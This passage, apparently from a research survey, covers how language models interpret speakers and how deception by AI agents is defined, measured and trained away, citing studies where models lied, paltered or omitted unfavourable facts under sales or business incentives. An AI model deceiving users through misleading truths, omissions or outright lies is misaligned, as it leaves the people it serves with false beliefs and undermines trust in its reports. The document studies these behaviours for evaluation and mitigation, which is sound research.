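*Doing Things with Words* (Lombardi and Lenci, 2025) puts the model in the hearer's role. In one scenario, someone asks, "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If only the hearer knows this, the question is a request, and the hearer should explain that the window won't open. If both know about the handle, and the hearer knows that the speaker knows, the speaker is more likely asking whether the window can still be opened.

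For one study, researchers wrote 40 scenarios, including hints, threats and sarcasm, and made five versions of each by changing what the two people knew. Two of the versions stated what each person knew about the other's knowledge. In November 2024, GPT-4o-mini was tested on choosing the hearer's next action from four options. It often chose wrongly, and it did no better in the versions that stated the second-order beliefs.

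Supplying the right belief was not enough for GPT-4o-mini, whereas Ackerman's list of beliefs almost eliminated errors. The difference may come from the models, since GPT-4o-mini was small even in 2024. The tasks may also explain it, because Ackerman's game has a clear best move, while the right response to a hint or a sarcastic remark is a matter of judgement. Lombardi and Lenci compared the model's choices with the answers they expected, not with what people chose.

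### Moore's paradox

Sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" show that hearers assume speakers are sincere. Such a sentence can be true, since it often rains without a person realising it, but the philosopher G. E. Moore noted in 1942 that it sounds absurd when anybody says it. The usual explanation is that the speaker, by asserting the first half, presents themselves as believing it, and then denies that belief in the second half.

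In October 2026, *Assertion and Belief* used such sentences to test 12 language models: four each from the Qwen3.5 and K2-Horizon families, three from Gemma 4, and Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers picked 200 simple statements from candidates generated by a language model and completed each in three ways. For the statement "The side gate is closed", the Moorean version adds "but I don't believe that", the coherent version adds "but that's okay", and the contradictory version adds "but it isn't". The models had to judge whether it made sense for a woman called Robin to say each sentence sincerely. Overall, they accepted the coherent sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least often, which is how people rank them.

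The models might have learned only that a certain string of words is bad. To check this, the researchers reworded the second half of the sentence or put other material between the halves, and acceptance was no higher than before in any model family. They then kept the words but changed the situation, so that a teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on their worksheet and add a comment. Robin's sentence is "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is sensible because reading something aloud doesn't commit you to believing it.

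The classroom setting might also make models more lenient about anything Robin says, so the study included two controls. One was the coherent sentence. The other was "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which is just as odd in the classroom as anywhere else, because Robin isn't reading the first half from the worksheet. The table shows how far the classroom setting changed acceptance, in percentage points:

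| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, first half on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean, first half not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

Most of the increase was therefore specific to the sentence Robin was reading, especially when the models reasoned. Without reasoning, some of the 40 points probably came from general leniency. The models' judgements depend on whether Robin is asserting something.

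### A hearer that doesn't follow its own speaker

A hearer could get these judgements right in two ways. It could consider what Robin would say in various situations and infer her situation from her words, as the pragmatic listener does in the Rational Speech Act framework. Or it could recall that philosophers consider such sentences absurd, except when somebody is quoting.

To tell these apart, the researchers described 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. To test how each model predicts what a speaker will say, they asked it how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. To test how it interprets what a speaker has said, they separately asked how likely each situation was, given Robin's sentence. If a model interprets sentences by reasoning from its own predictions about speakers, it should consider only situations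 in which it predicts Robin might have said the sentence.

Most models failed this test. In one situation, Robin has checked that a statement is true, but a feeling makes her believe it is false. For instance, she may have seen the safety inspection for a glass walkway but still feel sure it will give way. Most models predicted that Robin would say the walkway was not safe, rather than "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when given that sentence and asked what situation Robin was in, many of the same models treated this one as a real possibility.

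Without reasoning, models acting as hearers accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations they had ruled out as speakers, averaged by model family. With reasoning, this rose to between 27% and 58%. Only three models judged every situation the same way in both roles without reasoning, and only one did with reasoning.

Part of the mismatch may come from the study's rule for deciding that a speaker had ruled out a sentence, which was that its estimated probability was clearly below a cut-off of 4% to 15%, depending on the model. Suppose Robin would say the Moorean sentence 3% of the time in the walkway situation and never in any other. A hearer who reasons correctly should then be certain that she is in the walkway situation, because nothing else explains her words. The study would count this as a failure to follow the speaker. A more convincing test would apply Bayes' rule to the speaker's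 unrounded probabilities and compare the results with the hearer's probabilities.

The models' written reasoning independently supports the study's conclusion. The researchers used another language model to sort 1,741 reasoning traces by the steps they contained. Without context, the models cited Moore's paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief in 70% of the traces, and then rejected the sentence. In contexts that made the sentence acceptable, the models reinterpreted it in most traces, for example by taking the first half as a report of what Robin's notes say. None of the traces contained an inference from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. In the walkway situation, Claude Haiku 5.5 cited the rule every time and rejected the sentence about half the time, although the researchers count it as acceptable there. They caution that written reasoning may not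 reflect how a model reaches its answer.

A recalled rule can be accurate, and this one was flexible enough to allow for reading aloud, but it covers only the cases somebody has written about. It would not cover an ordinary sentence such as "Trucks used River Road at eight this morning." To foresee that the delivery agent will take this sentence to mean that the road is open, the warehouse agent has to consider what a speaker who knew about a closure would normally have said. A model could do well on Moore's sentences without reasoning this way. The paper leaves open whether models larger than these do so.

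### Beliefs inside the model

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Jafari, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Conversational Agents with Theory of Mind*, gave three small Llama 3 models people's negotiations from CaSiNo, the camping game also used to test MindDial and BEDA. They tried to recover from the activations how each camper ranked food, water and firewood.

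A simple statistical readout of the activations, called a linear probe, recovered both campers' rankings in at most 5% of negotiations. Guessing among the six possible rankings for each camper would get both right about 3% of the time. A more powerful method, LatentQA, trains a second language model to answer questions about the first one's activations. It recovered both rankings in up to 46% of negotiations, doing best with the largest model and the middle layers.

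That is well above chance, but it doesn't show that the Llama model had worked out the rankings. Its activations also carry information about the words of the conversation, and the second model may have inferred the rankings from those words. LatentQA was also not very consistent on a different benchmark, where even with the largest model it answered all six types of question about the same piece of information correctly only 16.4% of the time.

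Even if a probe can read a belief from a model's activations, that belief may not affect what the model says. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge this limit of probing, so they changed the activations to see whether the replies changed. At selected points in the negotiations, they adjusted the model to represent the belief, desire or intention that annotators had recorded there. For example, after one camper had stressed a need for water, they strengthened the model's representation of the other camper's belief that water was the first camper's priority. Three larger language models then judged whether the adjusted or the ordinary reply was closer to what the person had said next. The adjusted reply was judged closer 67% of the time for the 3-billion-parameter model and 63% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

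So changes of this kind can steer replies. But these averages combine beliefs with desires and intentions, and telling a model that the next speaker intends to show empathy, for example, reveals much of what the reply should contain. Because the researchers set the belief themselves, the experiment also doesn't show that the model would have used such a belief without their intervention.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) shows how a readable representation can be misinterpreted. The models read that Anna believes the cup is blue when it is really red. A small part of the activations controlled the answer to what colour Anna thinks the cup is. When the researchers copied that part from a text about a different colour, the answer changed to match. The same change altered answers about the cup's real colour almost as strongly,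 so the part held a colour without marking it as a belief or a fact. Someone who tested only the question about Anna could mistake it for the place where the model stores her belief. Another part of the activations, at the point where the question was asked, selected whether to report the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its real colour.

A probe that found "blue" in the first part could therefore be perfectly accurate and still give little evidence of whether the model distinguishes Anna's view from its own information. A speaker relies on that distinction to decide whether its hearer needs correcting.

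Even a mechanism that makes the distinction may not be specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct solves false-belief stories. One group of its components tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world, and another retrieved the answer. Detecting such a mismatch is as useful for reasoning about an outdated photograph as about an outdated belief. The study does not establish whether the model also has machinery specific to beliefs.

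For some purposes, a dialogue agent may need only this mechanism. If the delivery agent last heard about River Road yesterday, its belief is much like an old photograph, and noticing that the belief no longer matches the road's current state is enough reason to send an update. But unlike a photograph, a hearer can draw conclusions from a message or doubt the speaker, so a speaker with only this mechanism could not predict how the delivery agent would take the update.

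## True statements that mislead, and honesty measured by the hearer's beliefs

The warehouse agent can mention only that trucks used River Road at eight without violating FIPA's sincerity condition or lowering an honesty score that checks each sentence. A rule against such misleading but true statements would have to refer to what the hearer will conclude.

### A duty to block false conclusions

Joshi, Webber and Weischedel (1984), in *Preventing False Inferences*, applied such a rule to question-answering programs. They took it from earlier work and call it Joshi's revision of Grice's maxim of Quality. If a speaker plans to say anything that "may imply for the hearer something that you believe to be false", the speaker must add enough information to block the implication.

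Suppose someone asks a university's program whether Sam is an associate professor. He is, so "yes" is true. But most associate professors have tenure and Sam doesn't. The program can find the problem and repair its answer as follows:

1. It plans the direct answer, "Yes."
2. It considers the questioner's position. The questioner believes that most associate professors have tenure, will now believe that Sam is one, and has heard nothing to suggest that he is an exception.
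3. It predicts that the questioner will conclude that Sam has tenure.
4. It compares this conclusion with its own beliefs and finds that it is false.
5. It changes the answer to "Yes, but he doesn't have tenure."

The questioner in step 3 uses a default rule, which holds unless there is reason to think the case is unusual. Hearers expect a speaker to mention such a reason, so they take silence as a sign that the case is normal.

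Silence can also suggest that something is not the case, as Joshi, Webber and Weischedel explained in *Living Up to Expectations* (1986). A student who is failing a course asks an adviser whether she can drop it. The deadline has passed, so "no" is true. But she expects an adviser to see that she wants to avoid failing, and to mention any other way of doing so. If the adviser says only "no", she will conclude that there isn't one. An adviser who knows that she could get more time to finish the work therefore has to tell her. With S for the adviser and H for the student, the adviser's belief about her expectation is

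B_S B_H (if B_S p, then S will probably tell H that p)

This is a third-order belief, because the student's expectation concerns what the adviser will do with the adviser's own beliefs.

A speaker may also need to check whether the repaired answer misleads. Suppose a driver asks how to get to Marsh Creek on the Expressway, and the expert knows that Route 30 is faster. If the expert just gives the directions for Route 30, the driver may take them for directions to the Expressway.

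Since a hearer could draw many conclusions from an answer, Joshi and colleagues limit the duty to those the speaker can check against the beliefs it has in focus, roughly the ones it consulted to produce the answer. This keeps the computation manageable, but it could allow the misleading truth about River Road. If the delivery agent asks whether any trucks used the road this morning, the warehouse agent can answer from its gate log without opening the file that contains the county notice. The closure would then be out of focus, so the agent would have no duty to mention it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they need to define the focus more precisely. A designer could widen it to include anything that affects the hearer's likely goal, which here is choosing a road.

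A dishonest speaker can use the same procedure but skip step 5, because by step 4 the program has found a true answer that will make the questioner overestimate Sam's position.

### What the hearer makes of a suspicious remark

The hearer may also notice that something is wrong, and the best response depends on what the speaker is doing. *Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell, 2014) illustrates this with a conversation between two colleagues, Jones and Pratt. Jones has heard that Smith will be promoted to vice-president. Pratt says Smith got the promotion by flattering Bartleby, who runs the firm. Jones believes Smith earned it, so he has to decide what to make of Pratt's remark.

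He can start by asking what Pratt believes about the promotion, and whether Pratt has an ulterior motive. Isaac and Bridewell define an ulterior motive as a goal that takes priority over the ordinary conversational goal of saying only what one believes. Their labels then follow from the two answers:

| What Jones thinks Pratt believes | With an ulterior motive | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Smith earned the promotion | lying | misspeaking |
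| Pratt has no view | bullshit | ignorance |
| Smith got it by flattery | paltering | false belief |

If Pratt is lying, he might want to start a feud between Jones and Smith to improve his own chances of promotion. If he is bullshitting, he doesn't know or care why Smith was chosen, and may only want to seem well informed. If he is ignorant, he may be trying to find out the real reason. Jones could usefully offer evidence if Pratt is ignorant or mistaken, but it would be wasted if Pratt is bullshitting. If Pratt is lying, Jones would do better to find out what he wants.

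Isaac and Bridewell's full table has nine rows because it also lists what Jones thinks Pratt thinks Jones believes. This third-order belief matters only for the label "pandering". If Jones thinks Pratt believes he already blames flattery, Pratt may be saying so to please him. For the other labels, a second-order belief and a judgement about motive are enough.

Isaac and Bridewell prefer an analysis of pandering that depends on what the speaker thinks the hearer wants the speaker to believe. For example, a politician who praises Michigan's trees at a rally in Detroit is pandering if he does so because he thinks the audience wants him to admire the trees. It doesn't matter what he or the audience really thinks of them. This analysis has four levels, one of which is a desire instead of a belief.

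Paltering means telling the truth with an ulterior motive, so it covers truths told to mislead. But Isaac and Bridewell's example of it doesn't fit their table. Pratt knows that Smith earned the promotion and that Smith often flatters Bartleby, but he tells Jones only about the flattery. If Jones saw through this, he would think that Pratt believes the promotion was earned, which the table classifies as lying. This happens because the table tracks one proposition, while a misleading truth involves two. Pratt believes what he says, that Smith flattered Bartleby, but not what he wants Jones to conclude, that flattery won the promotion. A table would need a separate column for each proposition to distinguish a palterer from a liar.

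The framework also leaves open how Jones would discover Pratt's motive, and a transcript may not contain enough evidence to settle it.

### Intention or effect

Researchers who want to measure deception in AI systems have to decide whether a speaker's motive matters. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) sets out a definition from earlier work that requires intention. A speaker S deceives a hearer T about a proposition φ if:

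1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T has a false belief about φ.
3. S does not believe φ.

S counts as intending a result if it would have been willing to act differently had that result been guaranteed. In the paper's example, a weak defender holds its position, which leads an attacker to think it is strong and stay away. The defender would have been willing to retreat if the attacker were certain to stay away, so it intends to prevent the attack by holding its position.

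The same test works for the trucks on River Road. A designer can rerun the conversation with a delivery agent that will take River Road whatever it hears. If the warehouse agent then reports the closure, it had mentioned the trucks to influence the route. If it still mentions only the trucks, perhaps because it reads out the gate log to everyone, the test gives no evidence of such an intention. The test does not require inspecting the agent's internal states, but a hearer with only one transcript cannot run it.

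*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, leaves out intention for this reason. It compares what the system conveyed with a designated set of facts, and considers what the system presupposed, omitted or let stand. This resembles Singh's idea of judging agents by their public commitments, but it can catch misleading truths, which break none of the commitments on Singh's list. By contrast, the scoring guide in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) requires a clear attempt to mislead. It excludes ordinary mistakes, harmless omissions and open refusals to disclose.

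*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines deception by its effect, as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs. Suppose a language model tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it, when it doesn't. The model may lack accurate information, have learned in training to agree with users, or be pursuing a goal that the user's false belief would serve. All three cases can count as deception under this definition. The remedy still depends on the cause, since better training signals could correct the first two, while the third calls for limits on the model's goals.

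Shi and colleagues also surveyed 50 benchmarks for deception in language models. All test for made-up content, and nine test for omissions. Only three touch on statements that are technically true but misleading, and none makes these its main focus. Such statements are hard to test for because somebody has to judge what a hearer would infer from them.

### Counting the hearer's errors

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, propose a measure of this effect called belief misalignment:

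misalignment = (1/n) × (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖)

Here φ is a list of facts, each marked 1 if true and 0 if false. The hearer's beliefs about them are b₀ before the conversation and bₙ after the speaker's n utterances. The double bars add up the differences between two lists, which amounts to counting the hearer's errors. The formula gives the errors the hearer gained per utterance, and is negative if the hearer became better informed.

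In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples, a house is big and has a quiet location and a backyard, but no garage or basement. The buyer starts by believing it has all five features, and so makes two errors. The seller describes each feature truthfully, and the buyer ends with no errors. Over three measurements, the score is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67.

The measure can also detect deception that contains no false statement. In a demonstration set in a laptop shop, a customer asks about a touchscreen and the sales agent praises the "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer wrongly concludes that the laptop has a touchscreen, a light body and a long battery life. A language model asked to count deceptive utterances found none.

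Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight language models, all now old, including GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama 3.1. Each model played the speaker in four tasks:

- a seller tries to persuade a buyer to come and see a house
- a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy
- a charity worker asks for a donation
- two agents divide up books, hats and balls that each of them values differently

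Another language model played the hearer and was not told to suspect deception. After each conversation, a language model estimated what the hearer had believed at each point, and a language-model judge scored the speaker's utterances directly.

Twenty people then rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of the conversations. Belief misalignment matched their ratings best:

| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with human ratings |
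|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | growth in the hearer's errors | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | any change in the hearer's beliefs | 0.738 |
| Deception count | utterances the judge called deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | utterances the judge called false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | the judge's average rating from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

This supports measuring deception by what happens to the hearer. But with only 60 conversations, the small lead over deceptive regret could be due to chance. Deceptive regret also rises even when the hearer is learning the truth, and the house seller who told the truth throughout got a high score on it. The raters judged the conversations from outside, so the study doesn't show what a person in the hearer's place would have believed.

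Abdulhai and colleagues report that the models deceived in about 26% of turns, even with seemingly benign instructions. This figure matches the average deception count across the four tasks, which was 36% for the house, 12% for nutrition, 17% for the charity and 40% for the division of items. It therefore depends on the deception count, which agreed less well with people's judgments than belief misalignment, a measure that scores whole conversations.

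Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled the belief misalignment scores to run from 0 to 1, so the average of 0.41 under default instructions doesn't mean that hearers were misled 41% of the time. In the house task, the original scores generally ranged from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that left the buyer's number of errors unchanged would score 0.67. Seven of the eight models scored below that, so their buyers would on average have ended up better informed than they began. A seller could still have lied about the garage while telling the truth about everything else, and the average doesn't show how often this happened.

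Llama models trained to follow instructions scored lower than the same models without that training in the nutrition and charity tasks, but higher in the house task, where the larger model scored 0.67 with the training and 0.20 without it. The house result suggests that training a model to be helpful can make it more misleading when its task is to sell something. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly argues that models can become indifferent to the truth when training rewards them for the wrong thing, and lists paltering, empty rhetoric and weasel words among the results.

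### Whose mistake is it?

A hearer can also misunderstand an honest speaker, and a measure based on the hearer's beliefs will then rate the speaker as dishonest. Abdulhai and colleagues accept that this could happen in principle but say that their rational hearers avoid the problem, though two of their examples suggest otherwise.

In the first, the stipulated facts are that protein, water, exercise and cutting out carbohydrates all boost energy, while herbal tea doesn't. The patient starts with no errors and ends with two, about carbohydrates and exercise. Abdulhai and colleagues attribute the score of 0.33 to a hedged remark the nutritionist made about carbohydrates. But the patient's estimated belief about carbohydrates had already changed after the nutritionist's first message, which was only about protein. The patient also ended up wrong about exercise even though the nutritionist had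 called it one of the most effective ways to boost energy.

The language model probably treated the patient's preferences as beliefs. The patient began by asking for more protein and rejecting most of the other methods. After the first reply, the estimated beliefs matched the patient's list of preferences exactly.

In the second example, a donor wrongly believes from the start that a charity has a large team and has already helped 100 children, and the charity worker avoids mentioning that neither is true. The formula subtracts the errors the hearer began with, so the worker's silence about them adds nothing to the score. The score is still positive because the donor picks up two other false beliefs. One is that the charity isn't planning a kitchen in Kenya, although the worker had talked about the kitchen at length.

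So the formula misses cases where a speaker leaves a false belief in place, which Shi and colleagues' definition would count as deception. If the delivery agent already thinks River Road is open, the warehouse agent's remark about the trucks scores zero.

Telling a model to be honest raised its average belief misalignment in 20 of 31 comparisons, which also casts doubt on the measure. In the house task, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.68 by default, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that models may overcompensate by adding disclaimers. But the scores may also reflect something other than honesty, such as how well the hearer, or the model estimating the hearer's beliefs, followed the conversation.

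The study is also limited by its simulated hearer, which in the formal model believes almost everything the speaker states and learns nothing from what the speaker leaves out. The language model that estimates beliefs can make richer inferences, but it has little opportunity to do so in these tasks, because Abdulhai and colleagues deliberately avoided facts that are evidence for each other. In their example, a buyer is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms and wrongly infers that it has many bedrooms. The inference about Sam's tenure is of the same kind, so the study hardly tests the problem that Joshi and colleagues set out to solve.

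A more suspicious hearer would also change the scores, since hearers discount what an unreliable speaker tells them. *Recognizing Deception* (Bridewell and Isaac, 2011) describes a patient who complains of a headache, claims to be allergic to Tylenol and asks for Vicodin, an opioid painkiller that contains the same drug as Tylenol. A naive doctor believes each claim, while a sceptical doctor records it as something the patient wants her to believe. The patient is equally dishonest with both doctors, but would have a worse belief misalignment score with the naive one.

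Finally, the formula compares the hearer's beliefs with the facts, not with what the speaker believed. This matters little in the four tasks, where the speaker's instructions contain the facts. In other settings, a warehouse agent that sincerely reported a closure the county had since lifted would score as badly as a liar. A fairer test of honesty would compare the speaker's beliefs with what it expected the hearer to believe. But that requires access to the speaker's model of the hearer, which researchers have found hard to read from a language model's activations.

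### Training a speaker not to mislead

Despite these problems, Abdulhai and colleagues used belief misalignment as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different behaviours, and rewards make the better ones more likely. The researchers gave the reward at the end of each conversation, so the model could learn to avoid creating false beliefs that build up in the hearer over several turns.

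They trained a small Llama model on the house task and tested it on conversations it hadn't seen. These are some of the results:

| Model | Belief misalignment | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Standard instruction-trained Llama | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Llama trained on filtered example conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Llama trained by reinforcement to reduce misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

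Abdulhai and colleagues report the fall from 0.49 to 0.11 as a 77.6% reduction in deception, measured on one task against one comparison model. Task success also dropped by about a quarter, a change they don't consider significant. Some loss is to be expected, because an honest seller will put off buyers who want features the house lacks. Training on filtered examples halved misalignment relative to the standard model with almost no loss of success, so it may be the better option for a seller who cares about both.

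The training and the test also used the same measure and the same kind of simulated hearer. The model may have learned to inform its hearer, or it may have learned which phrases lead a language model to record the right beliefs. Human ratings of the trained model's conversations would help distinguish these possibilities, but the 60 conversations that people rated were used only to compare the measures.

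A speaker that people penalise only for causing false beliefs might also stop caring about literal truth, because hearers can learn to correct for exaggeration. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, show how this could happen. Suppose a job applicant knows her ability s, but her grades are s + x, where x is luck. She chooses what grades r to report, and the employer uses the report to form an estimate P(r) of her ability. A simplified version of her utility is

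U = P(r) − (c/2) × (r − s − x)² − (e/2) × (P(r) − s)²

The first term is her benefit from a high estimate. The second is a penalty for lying, which grows with the gap between her reported and real grades. The third is a penalty for deception, which grows with the employer's error about her ability. The weights c and e set the size of the penalties. The employer knows all this and interprets her report accordingly.

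These are the results if ability and luck each have a standard deviation of 1:

| Lying penalty c | Deception penalty e | Average exaggeration | Employer's uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 72% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 62% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 85% |

Doubling the lying penalty makes her report her grades more exactly, including the part due to luck, so the employer learns less about her ability. Doubling the deception penalty makes her adjust the report to reflect her ability, so the employer learns more, but she also exaggerates more. The employer expects the exaggeration and subtracts it, so it doesn't mislead them.

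In this setting, a true statement can mislead. With both penalties at 1, an employer who expects applicants to exaggerate would underestimate, by an average of 0.38, those who reported their exact grades. An employer who didn't expect exaggeration would overestimate the applicants who exaggerated.

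## Experiments on language-model agents whose interests differ

An employer who expects applicants to exaggerate can subtract the exaggeration and still learn the truth. Language models in the speaker's role often exaggerate in a way that is easy to subtract. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models on the cheap-talk game from the truck example. The warehouse agent knows what share of a truck its goods will fill and wants the delivery agent to reserve somewhat more.

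### The true value plus the bias

Each model saw the true value to six decimal places, the size of its bias and both sides' preferences, and then sent one short message. The bias ranged from 0 to 0.12. Some prompts were neutral, while others stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its own payoff. Four models were older, such as GPT-4o, and four were newer reasoning models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. The researchers logged 39,569 calls to the models, including those in the follow-up tests.

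The hearer was a statistical decoder, not another language model. It learned from one part of the messages which true values they went with, then estimated the true values behind the rest. The information score is 1 if this reveals which twentieth of the range the true value lies in, and 0 if it reveals nothing. In theory, a biased speaker should reveal only a rough interval, and the score should drop quickly as the bias grows:

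| Bias | Score in the most informative equilibrium | Average score of the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B because it broke the message format too often. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, but the models revealed nearly everything.

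The models stated the true value plus their bias. If the goods fill 0.45 of the truck and the bias is 0.12, the typical message is "0.57". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of this sum. A hearer who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true value. Some reports must have departed from this pattern at larger biases, or the score would have stayed at 1. Telling the models to be honest or to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference to how much they revealed.

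### Able to be vague, but not inclined to

The models may have been unable to work out the vaguer strategy. To check, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. With a bias of 0.12, for example, they told a model that there are two intervals, but it had to find the boundary, 0.26, itself.

Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 did so in 20% to 64%, and the four older models almost never did. The newer models could therefore produce the strategic message, but none adopted the strategy without the hint.

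The models may have recalled the answer instead of deriving it, because the formula for the boundaries is standard and probably appears in their training data. In another test, the researchers gave a false hint about the number of intervals, two more than the equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of messages. GPT-5.5 did so in at most 2%, and often sent labels such as "Interval 9" instead. GPT-5.5's success with the correct hint could mean that it had worked out the equilibrium, or only that it can divide a range into however many intervals it is told.

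An error in the decoder almost hid these results. The original version took the first number in each message and treated larger numbers as larger true values. This worked for "0.57", but the decoder also read "Interval 7" as 7 and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51, and put both on the same scale. As a result, GPT-5.5 appeared to use only two intervals at a bias of 0.01, with an information score of 0.17, when it had given the seven intervals to six decimal places in 80% of its messages.

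Hasani Balyani and colleagues corrected this by decoding each type of message separately, which raised that score to 0.54, close to the theoretical 0.53. They also searched the messages for intervals and compared these directly with the theory, without using a decoder. The percentages above come from that comparison.

### Honesty, or a failure to expect the correction?

If "0.57" describes how much of the truck the goods will fill, it is false. But according to the neutral and honesty prompts, the hearer will choose an action after reading the message, so a bare number could also be a sincere request to reserve 0.57 of the truck. The study doesn't establish whether the models used the number as a description or a request.

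The lack of vagueness also doesn't show that the models were honest, because vagueness didn't benefit them. The researchers fitted the decoder to messages the models had already sent, so adding the same amount to every report had no effect on its estimates. Against such a hearer, a speaker loses less by revealing everything than by following the equilibrium, as in the truck example. In 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, the hint left the speaker worse off. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them.

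The study inferred the models' strategy from their messages and didn't measure what the models expected the hearer to believe. In a separate check, it asked them which action each side would prefer. The newer models answered 41 of 45 questions correctly and the older ones 39 of 60. These questions tested whether the models knew what each side wanted, but not whether they could predict how the hearer would interpret a number.

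A new experiment could tell the speaker how the hearer interprets its messages. With goods that fill 0.45 of the truck and a bias of 0.12, different kinds of speaker would say:

| Speaker | To a hearer that takes the number literally | To a hearer that subtracts 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the hearer to know the truth | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Wants the hearer to reserve 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Ignores how the hearer interprets the number | 0.57 | 0.57 |

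All three might say "0.57" in the original game, depending on what they assume about the hearer.

Researchers could also ask the speaker what it expects the hearer to do. To keep the question from changing the game, they could ask it in a copy of the model's context and discard the answer. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes MafiaScope, a tool that uses this method in the party game Mafia. After every public statement, it asks agents which roles they think the other players have.

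### A hearer that can pay to check

In many real disputes, the hearer can check some of what the speaker says, at a cost. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this with a game called MixTalk. One language model speaks for a job applicant, an insurance claimant or a used-car seller. It receives a profile of 12 or 24 attributes, half of which the hearer can check. Each attribute it mentions reduces its payoff, as does each lie that a check exposes. The hearer, another language model, chooses what to check and then estimates the whole profile. Each check reduces the hearer's payoff.

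Five models played both roles. These are their average results with 12 attributes. Apart from rounding, a hearer's payoff equals its accuracy minus the cost of its checks:

| Model | Payoff as speaker | Accuracy as hearer | Cost of checks | Payoff as hearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
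| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models that are good in one role tend to be bad in the other. Kimi and Gemini fit this description, but GPT-4.1-mini did poorly in both. The hearers were almost equally accurate and differed mainly in how much they spent on checks, so the payoffs are weak evidence of which model is hardest to fool. When the researchers gave Grok advice based on the habits of the most successful hearers, its payoff rose by 3.6%, mostly because it spent less.

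To isolate the effect of checking, the researchers had Grok speak to GPT-5-mini under different rules. When GPT-5-mini couldn't check anything, Grok lied and exaggerated far more. When GPT-5-mini automatically saw the truth about every attribute Grok mentioned, the lies largely disappeared, but Grok left out more information that went against its interests. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate with automatic checks, less accurate with paid ones and least accurate with none. GPT-5-mini also wrongly rejected more true claims as checking became harder, so verification helps honest speakers as well as hearers. The version without checks also let Grok make claims for free, which may explain some of the extra lying.

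In theory, omitting unfavourable facts should stop working when claims are easy to check. Sellers whose cars have excellent brakes will mention them, so a buyer will take silence as a bad sign. Sellers with fairly good brakes then have a reason to mention theirs too, and the same reasoning applies to sellers with progressively worse brakes. But this requires the hearer to interpret silence correctly. In an example from Mahmud and colleagues, a claimant's agent omits the patient's risk factors. The insurer's agent notices the omission but wrongly associates it with more severe complaints, and judges the claim too favourably.

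MixTalk measures what the hearer came to believe by recording the hearer's final estimates. Researchers have to infer the speaker's expectations about the hearer's beliefs from what the speaker mentioned, invented or left out.

An apparent lie in such a game could also be an honest error, if the speaker misunderstood the facts. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) removes much of this risk by first asking a customer-service model a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund. It scores the model for deception only if the answer is correct. The model then talks to a simulated customer. The customer's trust determines how readily it checks claims, and that trust falls when it catches a false one.

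With a business incentive but no instruction to lie, some of the 18 models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several kinds of business. Rewarding honesty in a training experiment reduced lying under this incentive. Training based on how well the model deceived did not make it lie more often under the incentive, but its lies succeeded more often in conversations without the incentive. The benchmark measures what the speaker knows about the facts, but not what it believes about the customer's trust.

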